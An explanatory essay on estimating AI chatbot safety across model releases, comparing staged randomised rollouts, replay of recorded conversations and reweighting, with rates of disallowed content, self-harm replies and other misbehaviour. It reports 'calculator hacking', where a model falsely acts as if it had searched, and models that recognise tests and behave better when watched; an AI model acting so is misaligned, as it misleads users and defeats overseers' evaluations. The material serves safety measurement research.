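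OpenAI has published rates for successive versions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They studied the "Thinking" variants of four models, which reason before they reply. Another model checked the final reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

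| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

No version has the lowest rate in every row. GPT-5.4 gave less help with wrongdoing than GPT-5 but produced more than three times as much hateful content. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. At 5 cases per 100,000, even 500,000 replies would contain only about 25 cases of unsafe help with self-harm, so the fall from 5.0 to 3.7 is weak evidence of improvement.

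These rates depend on what people asked for while each version was in use, though not on anyone's willingness to report. Williams and colleagues also tracked the rates from week to week. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single version was in use than between one version and the next. The difference between versions was larger only for the kinds that varied most. Changes to the system prompt may have caused some of the variation within versions. Even with a perfect count of sessions, then, someone making a simple before-and-after comparison can mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the new model.

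Developers have three ways to improve on it.

### Random assignment during a staged release

A developer can make the two versions' users alike by choosing at random who gets the new version first:

1. Draw 10% of users by lot, give them the new version and leave the rest on the old one.
2. Keep each user on the same version for several weeks, so that habits formed on one don't carry over to the other.
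3. Draw random conversations from both groups and classify them without showing the classifier which version replied.
4. Compare the groups as originally drawn, even if some users switched versions themselves.

Suppose 10% of conversations with the new version are then about relationships, compared with 5% with the old version. The groups were alike at the start and used the product during the same weeks, so the new version must have caused the difference, unless it arose by chance. The rise from 1.35% to 1.70% would then be a real effect of the release, even though the new version is no more dangerous in a given conversation. If the new version also makes people talk to it more often, the developer should count harm per user, because harm per conversation would not reflect the extra conversations.

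Comparing rates of rare harms requires very large samples. If a harm occurs in 0.076% of conversations, a developer would need about 570,000 conversations per version for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase, or about 31,000 per version to detect a doubling. The real requirement is higher because several conversations with the same troubled user provide less information than the same number with different people.

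A trial of a few weeks also misses harm that takes months to develop, such as growing dependence on the model. And it exposes people to any faults in the new version, so it is unsuitable as a first test for serious dangers. Sharma and colleagues list randomised trials among the future work needed on disempowerment.

### Replaying the same prompts

Replay avoids that risk because no user sees the new version's replies. The developer draws recorded conversations at random and cuts each off after a user message. Both versions then write the next reply, and the same grader checks all the replies. Since the prompts are identical, a difference in harm rates can't come from case mix.

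If the developer later measures the new version in real use, the two results together show how much of a change came from the model and how much from its use. Suppose the old version misbehaves in 20 of 100,000 replies to its own users. The new version misbehaves in 15 of 100,000 replies to the same prompts, but in 24 of 100,000 once it has been released:

**24 ÷ 20 = (15 ÷ 20) × (24 ÷ 15) = 0.75 (model) × 1.6 (use)**

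The new model is 25% safer on the same prompts, but the prompts people wrote after its release are 60% more likely to produce misbehaviour. To tell whether the release caused this change in prompts, developers would need a comparison group that stayed on the old version, because replaying prompts can't show whether the change would have happened anyway.

Recorded conversations are also more realistic than standard safety tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of each kind of standard test as a test, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user.

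### Checking replay against real use

Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from earlier versions through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the predicted rates with those in real use. They did this retrospectively for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their predictions after the release but before looking at the real rates.

They compared replay with OpenAI's usual tests for nine kinds of disallowed content. The usual tests consist of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three version changes, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 20 of 27 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 16. In the 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was right in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7. But developers can't know before a release which rates will change that much.

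A simpler method, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, predicted the size of GPT-5.4's rates about as well as replay did. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but was no better on average.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find out why predictions failed, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and prompts were the same, any difference from real use beyond chance had to come from the replay system. Most of the biggest errors came from that system. Without them, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Developers who use replay to compare versions should run this check first.

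Tools are the hardest part to reproduce. An agent may edit files or send requests, and a developer can't let an untested model repeat those actions on live systems. OpenAI's team had another model imitate the tools' responses and tested this on 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. At first, a judge that had to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model had a copy of the code, records of earlier tool responses and similar aids, the judge chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, which is close to guessing. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, also replaces tools that change data with imitations. It acknowledges that this leaves the real system's side effects untested, and combines simulation with evaluation in live use.

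### What replay misses in long conversations

Replay usually tests one reply at a time, in a conversation that the old version conducted up to that point. Suppose a user becomes convinced of a conspiracy only if the model agrees with them three times in a row. The old version agrees 50% of the time and the new one 20%. Once the user is convinced, both versions give a dangerous reply 60% of the time:

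| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that reach the dangerous stage | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Dangerous replies at that stage | 60% | 60% |
| Conversations with a dangerous reply | 7.5% | 0.48% |

If the developer replays only the fourth reply, using the old version's conversations, the two versions look equally dangerous. In real use, the new version would give a dangerous reply in about one-sixteenth as many conversations. Replaying the earlier replies would show that the new version agrees less often, but not how this affects the rest of the conversation. Replay can also understate the new version's danger if it draws users into conversations that the old version would have ended.

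Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for reality distortion usually grew during a conversation, often over dozens of exchanges, so the limitation is serious for this harm. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This is somewhat reassuring for the misbehaviour they tracked, most of which a grader can recognise in a single reply.

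Replay also can't include requests that nobody made. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that old records omit work that was rejected before it reached the system, and that changing which model handles a task can change the tasks people submit. It therefore calls for evidence from a small live trial before wider use.

### Reweighting to a common task mix

A developer that has only records of ordinary use can sort random conversations from each version by task and standardise the rates to one mix of tasks. Suppose the rates are:

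| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship conversations, share of use | 5% | 15% |
| Rate in relationship conversations | 8% | 6% |
| Rate in all other conversations | 1% | 1% |
| Overall rate | 1.35% | 1.75% |
| Overall rate with the old version's mix | 1.35% | 1.25% |

The new version has a 30% higher rate in actual use but a 7% lower rate on the old version's mix.

Reweighting by subject needs no experiment, but it removes only the differences that the categories describe. "Relationships" covers both a birthday message and a question about leaving a violent partner, and a version could attract more questions about violent partners without any change in the category's share. The rise within subjects in Claude's feedback data would have remained after reweighting, whatever its cause.

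The categories also must not overlap. In Anthropic's chart, the five most common subjects add up to about 135% of conversations because one conversation can belong to several. A developer would have to assign each conversation to a single subject or combination of subjects before using the shares as weights. The developer should preferably base the assignment on the user's first message, since a version that turns a question about work into a personal conversation would otherwise change the conversation's category as well as the harm.

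### OpenAI's comparison on self-harm

In October 2025 OpenAI compared its models' replies in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI gave some results only as graphs or relative changes, so Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate the shares of undesired replies for their chatbot study. They estimated 60% for GPT-4o, 20% for the August version of GPT-5 and 8% for the October version. By these estimates, the October version gave undesired replies about 0.13 times as often as GPT-4o and 0.4 times as often as the August version.

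The comparison concerns one kind of conversation, but OpenAI chose difficult cases, and a ratio for those may not hold for ordinary ones. The later figures from Williams and colleagues show how far the two can differ for self-harm:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 ÷ GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies to difficult prompts | 5.1% | 7.2% | 4.7% | 1.3% | 0.25 |
| Unsafe replies per 100,000 in real use | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 0.66 |

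On the difficult prompts, unsafe replies fell by three-quarters from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. In real use they fell by about a third, and part of that drop could reflect chance or a change in how often people raised the subject. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 may also have been smaller in ordinary use than in OpenAI's test. However, Mengesha and colleagues note that models differ in how much their replies deteriorate over long conversations, and that later models do significantly better. A test with few long conversations would understate that part of the improvement.

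### What outsiders can check

People outside the company can run their own replay if both versions are still available. Williams and colleagues tested how well this works with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy is useful for comparisons across many kinds of misbehaviour, but a prediction about any one kind is weak evidence.

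Outsiders also usually can't see the model's private reasoning, which helps a grader recognise deception. Without it, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance. The test doesn't show how well public chats would predict the behaviour of agents or of other companies' models. Outsiders who use a model through its programming interface may also miss faults in the product around it, as the problems with Claude Code showed.

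Sharma and colleagues published their classification prompts, so other researchers can apply the same definitions to conversations that users donate, or to another company's model. Those researchers can't redraw the random sample or check how it was drawn.

OpenAI's team recorded its GPT-5.4 predictions and scoring rules in a public registry, so anyone can check whether they changed. The team registered a first set of predictions in March 2026, before the release, and a revised set in April. The real rates, however, come only from OpenAI. The team later found that it had registered one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made replay look better than it was. The team corrected and disclosed the error, but someone without access to the company's records could hardly have found it.

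The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice require some developers to collect and analyse data on their systems after release. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither specifies a method of analysis, so two developers can both comply and still produce rates that can't be compared.
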